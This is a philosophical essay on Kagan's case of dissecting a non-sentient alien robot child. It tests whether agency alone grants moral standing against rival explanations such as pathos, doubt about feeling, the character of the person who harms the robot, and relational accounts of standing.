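But evolution introduces distractions too. People often value wild species in a way they don't value products. And most creatures we know that evolved to defend their young so desperately are ones we think can feel, so a reader may assume the robots can feel too. One could test whether this matters by describing robots that left a factory without goals and acquired them over years of learning. If readers think these robots count for less than evolved robots with the same goals, origin is making a difference that agency can't explain.

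Unlike most of these features, curiosity is a fact about the scientist, not the robots. It makes the dissection easier to condemn, since almost any moral reason outweighs idle curiosity. The scientist could also have satisfied it without a dissection, for example by asking to see a repair manual, which a civilisation with industry presumably has.

Ladak's illustration of moral risk, with different numbers, shows how much this could matter. Suppose again that damaging the machine is 10 units worse than leaving it alone if the machine counts. Let *g* be how much better damaging it is if the machine doesn't count, and *p* your confidence that it does. Then leaving it alone is the better choice when

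10*p* > *g*(1 − *p*), which is the same as *p* > *g*/(*g* + 10).

With Ladak's gain of 2, this gives the earlier threshold of one in six. If the dissection would give you only a moment's satisfaction, worth say 0.1, the threshold falls to about 1%. Someone who is 98% sure that the small robot doesn't count could then sensibly answer that it would be wrong to dissect it. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show how readers could give Kagan the answer he wants while almost entirely disagreeing with him about whether the robot counts.

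They wouldn't judge the dissection as harshly as he does, however, because a 2% doubt about whether something counts doesn't usually make harming it horrendous. So it would help to ask readers how bad the dissection is as well as whether it is wrong. The scientist's slight reason for doing it can easily explain why someone thinks it mildly wrong. Someone who thinks it horrendous must also be responding to something else, which might be agency but could equally be the mother's pleading.

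### The solitary robot and the archive

To isolate agency from these other features, suppose you find a single robot on an otherwise dead moon. Some freak process formed it, and it has never met another of its kind. It is large and ugly. It can't speak, but it keeps tallies in its own notation. For forty years it has been cutting a channel to bring meltwater to a turbine, because it wants a power supply that will outlast its current one. When a rockfall buried a third of the channel, it chose a longer route that would hold instead of a quick repair. It feels nothing. You find it dormant, so it can't struggle, and you want to see what is inside.

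Now suppose you find a sealed vault on another planet, whose robot inhabitants died out long ago. The vault contains the only copies of all their novels, paintings and music. Nothing in it wants or does anything. You are curious how the plates that store these works function, but the only way to find out is to cut them up, which would destroy everything on them.

If you think it would be wrong to open up the solitary robot, then you can reach Kagan's verdict without a family, a culture or a plea, and agency becomes a much better explanation of it. But other explanations remain. You may feel sorry for the robot because it is alone. You may also admire the channel and not want forty years' work to go to waste. You could check this second explanation by supposing that the channel will get finished anyway. If you no longer mind what happens to the robot, you were probably worried about the channel.

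If you think it is fine to open up the robot, its agency evidently hasn't moved you. Kagan could reply that you have overlooked its plans because nobody in the story speaks up for them. This is a fair point, since people do overlook quiet victims. Readers may care too little when a story has no pathos, as well as too much when it has a lot.

If you think it's wrong to cut up the archive's plates, you accept that destroying something can be wrong even if it neither feels nor wants anything. It doesn't follow that the archive has moral standing. You might be thinking of the people who would have enjoyed the music, in which case the plates matter in much the same way as a wheelchair does. Or you might be thinking of the dead robots, who wanted their work to last, in which case you are responding to their agency. To rule out both explanations, we can suppose that the robots never cared whether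 their work survived, and that nobody else will visit before the planet's sun destroys the vault. If you still object to cutting up the plates, you probably think the art has value of its own.

Kagan can't easily use the reaction of a reader who would spare the archive but open up the solitary robot. If that reader also objects to dissecting the child, a more natural explanation than the child's plans would be its culture, its mother or a belief that it has feelings. Kagan needs readers with the opposite reactions, who would spare the robot but cut up the archive's plates.

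Many readers might want to spare both the archive and the robot, possibly for different reasons. Imagining a perfect copy of each can show whether the reasons differ. Once a perfect copy of the archive exists, there is much less reason to spare the original. But if the robot has moral standing, a duplicate on the next moon doesn't help it, just as a perfect copy of you wouldn't make it all right to kill you. So a reader who would be willing to dissect the robot once a backup existed was valuing it as a kind of artwork.

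Some readers would spare neither. Agency and art may well not matter to them, in which case they must object to dissecting the child because it pleads or because they think it feels. But agency and culture could also matter only in combination, so that neither would be enough alone. Because the two cases differ from each other in nearly every respect, they can suggest which explanations to take seriously, but they can't measure how much each feature contributes.

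### Are art and family just more agency?

A defender of Kagan can reply that the solitary robot has lost some of its agency as well as its family. To compose a symphony, a robot has to want it to sound a certain way, try things out and discard most of them. Raising a child takes years of planning, and politics largely consists of trying to get your plans adopted over other people's. All of these involve having preferences and acting on them. Even the mother's plea is an attempt to get something she wants. If readers are responding to agency, we should expect them to care less about robots that do none of this.

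The reply is right about composers and politicians, but it gives little reason to attribute agency to the victim. Having a mother doesn't show that the small robot has agency. As far as we know, it has never composed or governed anything, and the only thing we see it do for itself is protest. The impressive agency in the story belongs mostly to adults, who aren't the ones facing dissection.

The reply also conflates being able to act with having particular things to do. Robinson Crusoe didn't become less of an agent when he was shipwrecked. He lost his companions and many of his plans, but he made new plans, such as keeping goats and building fences. The solitary robot likewise has preferences, makes long plans and revises them when they fail. A defender could reasonably object that its life is narrower than that of a robot with friends and an orchestra, but the remedy is to give it more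 projects, which needn't be artistic or social.

Speech is harder to remove from the scenario, because some forms of agency may require language. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* suggests that typical adult humans owe their most powerful forms of agency to propositional thought, which can be true or false and can stand in logical relations. Such thought lets us form new beliefs and desires and use evidence to assess them. If it requires a language, a robot without one could still set goals but might be unable to reflect on whether they were good. The solitary robot therefore has a notation, and if it can reason in that notation, it doesn't need anyone to talk to.

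The reply also does not show that readers respond to the agency in an action rather than its style. Suppose the mother, instead of running up and begging, waits until you are asleep and quietly picks the lock on the cage. She wants the same thing and has probably planned more carefully to get it. If readers care less about her child in this version, the begging affected them for reasons unrelated to how much agency it showed.

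The victim's size and youth, its having a mother, its natural origin and the scientist's motive merely accompany its agency. A being could lack any of these features and still have equally complex preferences and plans, so the defender's reply doesn't apply to them. Finished works of art are also in this group, since the archive is full of them and has no goals. Making art, raising children, arguing and pleading are exercises of agency, and the defender is right that simply deleting those is unfair.

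The robots could instead spend their lives designing drains, with as much ingenuity and as many revisions as a composer puts into a symphony. If readers then care much less about the robots' civilisation, a loss of agency isn't the reason, because the robots have as much agency as before.

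## Do readers accept that the robots feel nothing?

Kagan needs readers to judge the dissection wrong while accepting that neither robot feels anything, which is probably the hardest thing he asks of them. The small robot protests, and its mother comes running, begs and loses her temper. Such behaviour is ordinarily most of our evidence that anyone else feels anything, since you can see a friend wince but can't feel her toothache. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the problem also arises with zombies such as those in Chalmers's runaway-train case, since they behave just as we do.

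A reader may say she accepts that the robots feel nothing and still judge the scene as though they did. Or she may almost completely believe it, but object to harming them because of her remaining doubt. Either way, she has judged a robot that feels or might feel, so her verdict doesn't show that agency is enough without feeling.

But a reader can accept the stipulation that a robot feels nothing and still be reluctant to harm it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, describe a show at Disneyland starring ASIMO, a humanoid robot about four feet tall with big dark eyes. By the end, Schwitzgebel felt he would be very reluctant to shoot the robot, though he might quite enjoy shooting his laptop. Yet he and Garza assume that ASIMO is no more conscious than the laptop. Readers undermine Kagan's argument only if they call the dissection wrong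 because they believe the mother is suffering.

Many readers may not accept the stipulation that the robots feel nothing. Schwitzgebel and Garza cite evidence that, from infancy, people more readily attribute mental states to things that have eyes, seem to move towards goals and respond to what others do. Kagan never mentions eyes, but most readers probably imagine the robots with them. And if seeing harm itself leads people to attribute more of a mind to the victim, the scientist's use of a knife also makes the stipulation harder to accept.

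### Telling people that "all is dark inside"

In *Zombie Intuitions*, Fischer and Sytsma tested how readily people imagine a being that behaves normally but has no experience. Their participants were native English speakers raised in North America, with little or no training in philosophy. They read that scientists scan a person and build a molecule-for-molecule copy, which behaves just like the original, but "all is dark inside". Some participants read about a "duplicate" and others about a "zombie". They then rated statements about the copy, including one that it would be able to have conscious experiences.

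Fischer and Sytsma looked at the 188 participants who clearly accepted that the copy had the same body and behaviour as the original. Only 16–20% of them, depending on the statement, denied that it was conscious when the story called it a duplicate, compared with 31–40% when the story called it a zombie. The rest agreed that it was conscious or took no side. Fischer and Sytsma think people automatically infer experience from a normal body and normal behaviour, and that the word "zombie" partly counteracts this because film zombies seem to have no inner life.

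Liu (2022), in *All is Dark Inside*, suspects that many participants didn't understand the sentence about darkness. Chalmers had used the phrase to illustrate a plain statement that zombies have no conscious experience, but these participants read only the metaphor. "Dark" can also mean sinister or pessimistic, and Fischer and Sytsma themselves conjectured that some people took the phrase to mean "full of bad thoughts and feelings". Liu suggests saying instead that, when it comes to the duplicate's mind, the lights are on but nobody is home.

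Kagan says much more plainly that the robots aren't sentient, that they lack qualitative experience, and that there is "nothing that it feels like" to be one. But the last phrase may help ordinary readers less than philosophers expect. One of Fischer and Sytsma's four statements about consciousness was that there is something it would feel like to be the duplicate. Answers to the other three correlated strongly, as they should if people thought they were all about the same thing. Answers to this one barely correlated with them, and many participants chose the neutral midpoint. Someone who hasn't read much philosophy may not realise that "nothing that it feels like" is supposed to mean that the mother isn't upset.

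Chalmers (2022), in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, objects that the experiment asks the wrong question. Apart from the sentence about darkness, it asks whether a duplicate of a person would be conscious, and his own answer to that is "Yes, of course!" He claims only that we can coherently conceive of a duplicate that isn't, and the researchers didn't ask about that. (They had tried asking in a preliminary study, but the answers suggested that people without philosophical training don't have a firm grip on what "conceivable" means.)

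This is a good defence of Chalmers's use of zombies to argue that consciousness isn't physical. It helps Kagan less, because he asks readers for an immediate verdict on a case, so what they spontaneously suppose matters at least as much as what they could conceive of with effort. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubts that even effort is enough. He thinks philosophers who claim to conceive of zombies "invariably underestimate the task" and end up imagining something that violates their own definition.

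We can't simply apply the percentages to Kagan's robots. The robots are made of metal and have no human brains, so readers may find it easier to deny that they feel. On the other hand, nobody in the experiment begged for a duplicate's life. Accepting the robots also requires assuming less than accepting zombies, which are usually supposed to be physical copies of us. In a survey of philosophers by Bourget and Chalmers, about 60% judged zombies conceivable and 16% inconceivable. Even the philosophers in the second group could consistently accept a metal robot that behaves much as we do and feels nothing.

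### Accepting a sentence without imagining it

Authors can usually make something true in a story just by saying so, but *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* (Weatherson, 2004) discusses exceptions. In one of Weatherson's stories, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*, a couple stand arguing in the fast lane of a motorway, so a driver called Craig shoots them and the traffic starts moving again. Readers accept all of this, but when the narrator adds that Craig did the right thing, they don't accept that this is true even in the story.

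Weatherson explains this kind of resistance by saying that some claims can be true only because of more basic facts. Whether Craig acted rightly depends on what he did and why, and nothing we know about that would make it right. Philosophers disagree about whether such resistance occurs outside morality, but the explanation isn't limited to morality. Whether the robot mother feels anything presumably depends on more basic facts about her too. Readers who think metal can't feel will easily accept Kagan's stipulation that she feels nothing, but the scenario gives no explanation for the missing feeling to those who think feeling depends on what a mind does. They have just read about friendships, plans and literature.

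Jonathan Weinberg and Aaron Meskin explain the resistance as a clash between parts of the mind. You decide to imagine that Craig acted rightly, but the details of the story lead your capacity for moral judgement to the opposite conclusion, so you can't keep imagining it. Something similar could happen with the robots. You decide to imagine a mother without feelings, but whatever normally lets you hear distress in a voice responds to her begging.

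But readers may not notice any clash. The philosopher Kendall Walton points out that you can recognise that something is true in a story without imagining it. Tamar Gendler thinks we can even imagine contradictions, by attending to different parts of a story at different times. She wrote a tale in which twelve both is and isn't the sum of five and seven. Kagan's readers might likewise believe that the robots feel nothing while they read about the science, and forget it by the time the mother appears. If you asked them afterwards whether they had accepted the stipulation, they would sincerely say yes.

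Kathleen Stock argues that readers who resist a claim can often imagine it being true once they have the right context. If she is right, telling Kagan's readers *why* the robots feel nothing might help them imagine this.

### The child who acts as if pain were unpleasant

One of the commenters under Shiller's post had this sort of difficulty with Kagan's story. His intuitive reaction was that the robots are conscious or reasonably likely to be, and he asked, "How could they not be conscious?" He found the appeal to "our best science" too vague to help. (It is also a little odd that scientists have settled this before finding out how the robots work. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that if we opened up a being that behaved like us, we might have very little idea what to look for.)

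The commenter then offered a more concrete case. People with pain asymbolia feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. Suppose a child with this condition has learned to cry, plead and talk about pain just as other children do. This child and a typical child both need surgery, and the asymbolic child needs the operation that most children would find more painful. You have only enough painkillers for one child. He would give them all to the typical child.

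He predicted that people would dismiss the asymbolic child's apparent pain more easily than the robots', even though the child is far more like us. He thought this showed that our intuitions are irrational. Kagan says that the science is correct, which already makes it certain that the robots feel nothing, so a concrete explanation can make the absence of feeling easier to believe without making it more probable.

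Then he raised two objections to his own inference. The painkillers are scarce in his example, so people could give them to the typical child and still think the other child should have some if there were plenty. People might also have a good reason to treat the cases differently, since they may be unsure whether a being needs sentience to have moral standing but quite sure that this particular child's pain responses don't indicate anything that matters much.

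Shiller replied that the asymbolic child presumably doesn't care about the pretended pain, whereas readers are supposed to imagine that the robots care about each other as much as unconscious things can. Shiller said he would find the case less clear if the child constantly worried about not getting the painkillers and gave up other things for them. The commenter answered that a child who was very committed to the pretence might do all that anyway.

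Shiller is right that the cases differ. They also differ in that the child is conscious and obviously has moral standing, so we can only use the example to judge whether one kind of plea should count. But the example does show how an explanation can make an absence of feeling believable, since we know how this child came to cry without minding the pain. Kagan's robots have no such history. He made them evolve naturally, so nobody could have programmed the mother to plead, but this also removes the most obvious explanation of how she could plead without feeling anything.

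### Three ways to build an unfeeling robot

To explain how the robots could fail to be conscious, Shiller pointed out that theories of consciousness rarely place any requirements on a creature's motives, and he gave three examples.

In global workspace theory, the mind's specialised systems share information through a central store, like a noticeboard that everyone in an office reads. Without a noticeboard, the staff could still reach the same decisions by sending each other memos. A robot organised that way would, on this theory, make decisions without being conscious.

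The commenter doubted that it would work. To do sophisticated things flexibly, the robots would probably need something like working memory, which might amount to a workspace. Even if each system had its own workspace, he didn't see why these shouldn't count together as one distributed workspace. Shiller's reply works only if there is a reason why sharing information through a central workspace makes a difference that passing it efficiently between systems doesn't.

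According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the creature represents itself as being in that state. If you were irritable all morning without realising it, on these theories your irritation would become conscious only when you became aware of it in the right way. Shiller suggested that a creature could have concerns much like ours and never reflect on them.

The commenter found this more plausible, but thought it strange that the robot mother, if asked whether she cared about her child, might say no or be confused by the question. She could recognise that her child cares about things but not that she does. This is hard to reconcile with Kagan's story, where she makes emotional pleas, or with a civilisation that has literature and politics, since its politicians would never be able to say what they wanted. The commenter allowed that the robots might represent their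 own states in some way other than the kind a higher-order theory requires, which would let the mother speak normally.

Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another as a unified whole. Two systems could therefore do the same things at a high level, yet only one might be conscious because their fine-grained workings differ. This theory suits Kagan best, because the mother could say everything a loving mother would say without being conscious. The commenter objected that the theory implies consciousness is extremely common, since in practice it requires little more than signals that loop back. He thought robots without such loops would need impossibly large networks. He also thought the theory was badly wrong, so it could hardly help him imagine the robots.

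Shiller's answer shows that unconscious agents are possible if the right theory is true. But a reader who accepts, for example, that the robot mother's systems exchange memos instead of using a noticeboard may wonder why that should make it all right to cut up the mother's child. Shiller similarly asks in his post why one way of organising information should matter so much morally. Another commenter replied that if the pattern seems so unimportant, we should doubt that consciousness consists in it. A concrete explanation could therefore lead one reader to agree with Kagan and another to doubt that the robots lack feeling.

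The commenter who devised the asymbolic child also had a more principled reason to resist the stipulation. He is an illusionist, someone who thinks that consciousness as philosophers usually describe it is an illusion. He leans towards the view that a being counts morally if things seem to matter to it, as they do when it wants something or judges it important, and he thinks the robots meet this condition. But he doesn't quite agree with Kagan, because he doesn't draw the sharp line between agency and experience that the story requires.

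### Could something that feels nothing want anything?

Another commenter raised the possibility that nobody can accept Kagan's description because it is incoherent. According to the phenomenal intentionality thesis, only conscious beings have mental states that are really about anything. A desire for tea is about tea, so a being without consciousness can only behave as if it had one, much as a thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room to be warm. If this is right, any reader who imagines the robots really wanting things has imagined conscious robots, even if she believes she hasn't.

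Shiller replied with an example. Suppose you have a desire to be near the ocean that you never think about. You feel no longing, but you find yourself quickly accepting invitations to the beach, and you aren't any happier when you get there. Shiller asked whether the commenter would deny that this state is about the ocean. The commenter was tempted to deny that it is a mental state at all. The commenter's reason was that it may be convenient to describe you as wanting to be near the ocean, but it can be just as convenient to describe a chess program as wanting to win.

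Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, mentions a compromise that the example doesn't rule out, on which desires can be unconscious but only a conscious being can have them. You could then have your desire for the ocean, since you are conscious of other things, but the robots couldn't have any desires. Chalmers thinks this view relies on contestable philosophy of mind, and he is willing to grant for the sake of argument that zombies have desires. He also cites neuroscientists who distinguish wanting from liking and argue that each can occur without the other. That is a reason to think that wanting doesn't require pleasure, but it doesn't show that a being with no experience could want something.

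The ocean example also counts partly against Kagan. Shiller thinks satisfying this desire wouldn't count for much, largely because it has no effect on your conscious states. If that applies to robots, they could want things without those desires making them matter. Kagan could answer that your taste for the beach is a minor quirk, whereas the robots' desires fit together into plans for their lives. I expect that answer to persuade mainly people who already think the robots matter.

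### A 5% doubt

Suppose a reader thinks that only beings that feel have moral standing, and is 95% sure that the small robot feels nothing. Say that satisfying the scientist's curiosity is worth 1, that dissecting a child that can feel does 1,000 worth of harm, and that leaving it alone is worth 0. These numbers are invented. The expected value of the dissection is

1 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −49.

She should therefore say that the dissection is wrong. If she were 99% sure that the robot feels nothing, the expected value would still be −9. It becomes positive only if she is more than 99.9% sure. Her verdict doesn't depend on the robot's agency.

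In Kagan's story the science is correct, which rules out any doubt that the robots feel nothing. But nobody has such a guarantee in real life, and readers who have learned to be careful around apparent distress may stay careful while reading a one-paragraph story.

A larger benefit would help to reveal the doubt. If the dissection were worth 60 instead of 1, its expected value would be 60 − 50 = 10, and this reader should allow it. Someone who judged the scene as though the robot certainly felt pain would object unless the benefit exceeded 1,000. Someone who agreed with Kagan about agency might do the same, so researchers would also have to ask readers what they think the robots feel.

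A reader who is certain that the robots feel nothing can still be unsure whether they matter morally. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to think that zombies don't matter, but if he really had to choose, he would kill one conscious chicken to save a planet of zombies, even if he were certain that the zombies weren't conscious. One of his reasons is that he might be wrong about morality. He argues that a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken, since 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. Kagan's stipulations about the robots don't settle what his readers believe about ethics. Someone who reasoned like Chalmers could accept the whole story, think it unlikely that the small robot has moral standing, and still tell the scientist to put down the knife.

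## Could dissecting the robot be wrong for reasons outside its mind?

A reader may be certain that the small robot feels nothing, and give no weight to its plans, but still think the scientist should leave it alone. She might worry that the dissection would harm his character, or be shocked by what it reveals about him. Or she might think the robot matters because it is somebody's child. None of these reasons depends on the robot's mind, so if one of them explains her verdict, it isn't evidence that agency gives a being moral standing.

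### Acting wrongly and wronging someone

A driver who speeds through a red light at an empty crossroads acts wrongly, but it is hard to say whom he wrongs. If he hits a cyclist, he wrongs her, so she can complain on her own behalf and he owes her an apology. Kagan's argument depends on the scientist wronging the small robot in this way. But a reader could call the dissection wrong, as speeding through the empty crossroads is wrong, without thinking that it wrongs the robot.

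It can help to ask who could release the scientist from a duty not to dissect the robot. If you promise to help a friend move house, she can release you from the promise but her neighbour can't, because you owe the help to her. Suppose an elderly robot hears about the research and offers itself for dissection. If you no longer object, you probably thought the scientist owed it to the robots to respect their wishes. If you object just as strongly, something other than the robot may be worrying you, although some people think that nobody can validly consent to their own killing. The test is imperfect because a willing robot doesn't protest, which also removes much of the pathos.

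The most familiar indirect duties don't apply to Kagan's case. The philosopher Robert Sparrow discusses two of them in Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, written after a woman in Brisbane kicked a dog-shaped robot in the head. Damaging a robot may wrong its owner, as damaging a bicycle would, but that can't explain why we mind when people abuse their own robots. Kicking a robot may also upset onlookers, but Sparrow thinks this is a weak reason not to do it, since almost any act will upset somebody, even one that is clearly right. In Kagan's story, nobody owns the small robot, and the only onlooker feels nothing. If the scientist has an indirect duty to spare the robot, he probably owes it to the people he will meet afterwards.

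### Does cutting up robots make people cruel?

Immanuel Kant thought that a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work violates no duty to the dog. In Kant's view, only rationally autonomous beings have moral standing, and dogs aren't rationally autonomous. But he thought the man damages his own humanity, because people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people too.

Several writers on technology have extended this argument to robots. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, formulates it roughly as follows:

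1. People who make a habit of mistreating sentient-like robots become likelier to mistreat other people.
2. We shouldn't do anything that makes us likelier to mistreat other people.
3. So we shouldn't mistreat sentient-like robots.

Sentient-like robots look and behave as if they could feel. Mistreating one means treating it in a way that would be wrong if it had moral standing, which Flattery calls moral status. The argument is meant to work even if no robot has moral standing.

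Kate Darling is the best-known advocate of the argument. She writes that treating animals inhumanely makes us inhumane people, and that the same reasoning applies to robotic companions. She therefore thinks we should consider protecting such robots by law. As evidence, she cites reporting laws in many American states, which reflect the fact that animal abuse and child abuse often occur together.

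Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, replies that this correlation doesn't show that harming animals causes anyone to harm people. Some people may be violent towards whatever is in reach. She also points out that we believe animals feel pain and robots don't, so someone who gets used to hitting robots needn't be getting used to hurting anything.

Sweeney thinks of a social robot as a machine onto which we project a fictional character. She expects distress about a damaged robot to fade much as it can after a film, when you leave the cinema in tears over a character's death and are laughing about it a few minutes later. David Levy, who has argued for robot rights (not the Levy who doubts that standing requires consciousness), worries that children who see their parents hit a robot will think it acceptable to hit people. Sweeney answers that children see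 their parents hit crashed laptops without drawing that conclusion. She also mentions a study suggesting that children don't start talking to humans the way they practise talking to artificial agents.

Flattery doubts that our beliefs about robots protect us as much as Sweeney supposes. In a 2015 Boston Dynamics video, an employee kicks a robot dog called Spot, which staggers sideways with its legs moving frantically. Nobody thought Spot was in pain, but many viewers were uncomfortable or angry. Similarly, participants in a workshop Darling ran refused to destroy toy dinosaurs they knew felt nothing. Flattery concludes that our moral reactions depend more on how a thing behaves than on what we believe about it. These reactions may weaken if we keep suppressing them with robots, and we need them with people because we don't have time to deliberate about every encounter.

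These examples are good evidence that people have such reactions to robots. But the argument also requires that suppressing the reactions weakens them, and that people treat other humans worse as a result. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some people to mistreat lifelike robots for several months, then comparing how they and a control group treat other humans. Flattery knows of no study that shows a causal link.

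The closest evidence comes from research on video games and cruelty to animals. Flattery cites an American Psychological Association review that linked violent video games to more aggression and less empathy, but other research found no such link, and nobody has shown conclusively that the games cause real violence. He points out that an ethics board would be unlikely to approve a study of whether players go on to assault people, so the lack of proof isn't surprising. He thinks cruelty to animals is a better comparison because a robot, like an animal, is physically present. But he accepts that research hasn't established that cruelty to animals causes cruelty to people. The first premise is therefore a reasonable guess with little direct evidence.

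Even if the guess is right, it fits Kagan's case badly. The premise is about people who regularly mistreat robots, but the scientist dissects only one. A Kantian might well worry about a research institute that dissected small robots every day, but dissecting one is unlikely to change the scientist much. Flattery also concedes that heavy drinking and stressful jobs such as policing probably make people more likely to treat others badly. Yet we don't usually think that taking a stressful job is horrendous, which is how Kagan describes destroying the robot.

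Flattery concludes that if sentient-like robots endanger humans by wearing away our sympathy, building as few of them as possible would be safer than building them and granting them rights. Nobody built Kagan's robots, so the nearest equivalent would be to advise humans to keep away from the planet.

Kant might not need the argument about habits in this case. He based moral standing on rational autonomy, not sentience, so a strict Kantian who judged the robot mother rationally autonomous would have to grant her standing directly. The Kantian would then be close to Kagan's conclusion about her, but would still have to decide what to say about her child.

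### What sort of person would do that?

Sparrow objects to violence against robots for reasons that don't depend on its effects. Suppose you find your ex gleefully taking a baseball bat to a robot made to look like you. He may never hurt a person, but you would struggle not to draw conclusions about how he feels about you. Similarly, someone who treats "male" robots well and "female" robots badly seems sexist even if he is perfectly polite to women. Sparrow thinks these acts express attitudes that are wrong in themselves, and he borrows Aristotle's question of what sort of person would do such things.

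Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Why Care About Robots?*, calls the argument from virtue probably the strongest ethical argument for not mistreating robots, because it doesn't require evidence that people who abuse robots go on to abuse humans. But in his version, repeatedly mistreating robots worsens a person's character, which is also a causal claim that needs evidence. Sparrow's version doesn't need such evidence, because the ex already had the attitude when he picked up the bat.

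Sparrow's version still requires a bad attitude in Kagan's scientist. The robots in Sparrow's examples represent people, such as women or a former partner, and the robot in Brisbane represents a dog. Kagan's robots evolved on another planet, so they don't represent us, however much they resemble us. The scientist is also curious rather than gleeful. If he is callous, it must be because he carries on while a child protests and its mother begs. But he knows that neither of them feels anything, and we don't call someone callous for eating during a harrowing film.

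A critic could answer that the scientist is callous because he disregards what the robots want. But disregarding their wants is callous only if those wants deserve some regard, and a critic who accepts that already agrees with Kagan that the robots count. The virtue account would then no longer be an alternative to Kagan's view.

A better answer is that decent people find it hard to cut something open while its mother pleads for it, even if they know that nobody is suffering, and that someone who finds it easy lacks something. I find this plausible, but it criticizes the scientist rather than the dissection. Good surgeons, after all, learn not to flinch. It also implies that a scientist who wept as he cut would deserve less criticism, and Kagan presumably wouldn't think the tears made much difference to the robot.

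Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, considers a possible asymmetry between virtue and vice that could help readers examine their own verdicts. He thinks that viciousness towards a robot is real viciousness, but he has no inclination to praise someone for being kind to one. His explanation draws on the practical wisdom that virtue requires. Coeckelbergh replied that we should judge virtue and vice in the same way. He argued that vice also requires practical wisdom, since you can't deliberately harm a robot without knowing where it is vulnerable.

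Another human might go to some trouble to let the small robot out of its cage and take it back to its mother. If you think the scientist is vile but the rescuer is merely eccentric, your verdict fits Sparrow's account. If you think the rescuer has done something good for the robot, you are probably treating it as a being that matters morally.

### Could having a family be what gives the robot standing?

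The Kantian and virtue accounts are both about the human. Coeckelbergh objects that they give robots only a "weak" standing, which depends on someone else's. Flattery answers that this can't count against the Kant-inspired argument, which assumes from the start that robots don't matter in themselves. That is a fair defence of the argument, but a reader who feels that the scientist wrongs the small robot itself isn't thinking about his future colleagues, and neither account captures her intuition.

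Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, another philosopher of technology, offer an account that does. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh 2025), they write that philosophers usually decide who counts by choosing a property that gives a being standing and checking whether the being in front of them has it. (The paper uses both "status" and "standing" to mean standing.) Kagan and his critics all do this, although they disagree about the property. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh ask how anyone could know which property matters, or be sure that another being has it.

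Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think we meet others, respond to them and start treating some of them as mattering, and only afterwards find properties in them that seem to justify this. Gunkel takes from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas the idea that another being can call for a response from us before we know what it is. Coeckelbergh emphasises language and culture, which shape how a robot appears to us before any of us asks whether it matters morally. He compares moral standing to money, because a banknote is only paper until people collectively treat it as money.

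On this relational view, readers who respond to the mother and her plea aren't making a mistake. Her arrival is the kind of encounter where Gunkel thinks obligations begin. Coeckelbergh would also be suspicious of Kagan's setup, in which readers are told in advance what scientists have found the robots lack. He objects to the usual procedure of reducing a being to a few properties and viewing it from no particular standpoint, which he calls "a kind of moral dissection". If he is right, a philosopher who removes the robot's family to test whether agency is enough for moral standing may be removing part of what gives the robot that standing.

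The most common objection is that a being's standing would then vary with our attitudes. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that standing is a social fact, not a matter of individual opinion, just as one person can't turn a button into a coin by deciding it is one. They also defend a pluralism in which cultures interpret shared norms differently.

This reply deals with an individual who decides that his neighbour doesn't count, but it doesn't obviously help when a whole society agrees. In a society that treats slaves as property, the social fact is that slaves are property. Coeckelbergh doesn't want to accept this, writing that people have "often been mistaken" in denying standing to slaves and animals. But if a society can be mistaken about who counts, standing isn't simply whatever that society confers. He and Gunkel could say that the slave owners failed to answer a call that the slaves really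 made on them. They would then need to explain why a slave makes such a call and a button doesn't, which is difficult without mentioning anything about the slave.

Sætra (2021) makes a similar point in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*. He suspects that the relational view relies on properties after all, because how we relate to something depends on what it is like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they always meant to include properties, but as they appear to us within a relationship, and that the usual approach is really a disguised form of their own. The philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks they are probably right that people care first and find reasons later, but that a being's mental properties still help to determine how we ought to treat it.

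Sætra also thinks the view leads to absurd results. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man befriends a volleyball, and children become devoted to their security blankets. If the man's feelings are enough, the volleyball has standing; otherwise, somebody has to decide which relationships count, and Sætra asks who.

He uses Paro, a robotic seal, to raise a problem about beings that nobody relates to. If you grow fond of one Paro, you might acquire responsibilities towards that seal, but your fondness doesn't give you any towards an identical Paro in a warehouse. A defender of the relational view could reply that people *could* form a relationship with the second seal. But the capacity to form relationships with people is a property, so this reply returns to the property-based approach that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reject. The solitary robot digging its channel on a dead moon is in a worse position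 than the seal in the warehouse, because it is also ugly and can't speak.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could reply that you start relating to the solitary robot when you find it, and then have to decide how to respond. This reply protects the robot from anyone who stops to look, but not from someone who blows up the moon from a distance without knowing anything is there.

### Whose relationships count?

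The small robot has a mother and a people, but almost no relationships with humans. No human had met a robot until the scientist arrived, and the small robot's only relationship with him is as his captive.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh usually say that a being's standing depends on its relationship to humans, and that robots and AI systems should get theirs from the roles they play in human society. The small robot plays no such role. Sætra objects that this view makes humans the source of all standing and seems to make what happens in the other being irrelevant. He points out that Gunkel had criticised Darling for being human-centred in much the same way. A review of Gunkel's book *Robot Rights* on an LSE blog also notes that his view still needs a human subject who encounters the other being.

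If only relationships with humans count, the mother's devotion can protect her child only by affecting us. A scientist who is moved by her plea has a reason to stop. It is less clear what reason an unmoved scientist has, and he is the one who would carry out the dissection. Gunkel would say that she calls on him to respond whether or not he listens, but Gunkel would then need to explain how her plea differs from a recording.

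According to Sætra, the animal ethicist Clare Palmer holds a relational view in which actual interactions create responsibilities. If this applies to beings without feelings, the scientist became responsible for the small robot when he put it in a cage. This is a sensible view of captors, but it gives him no reason to spare a robot he shoots from a distance.

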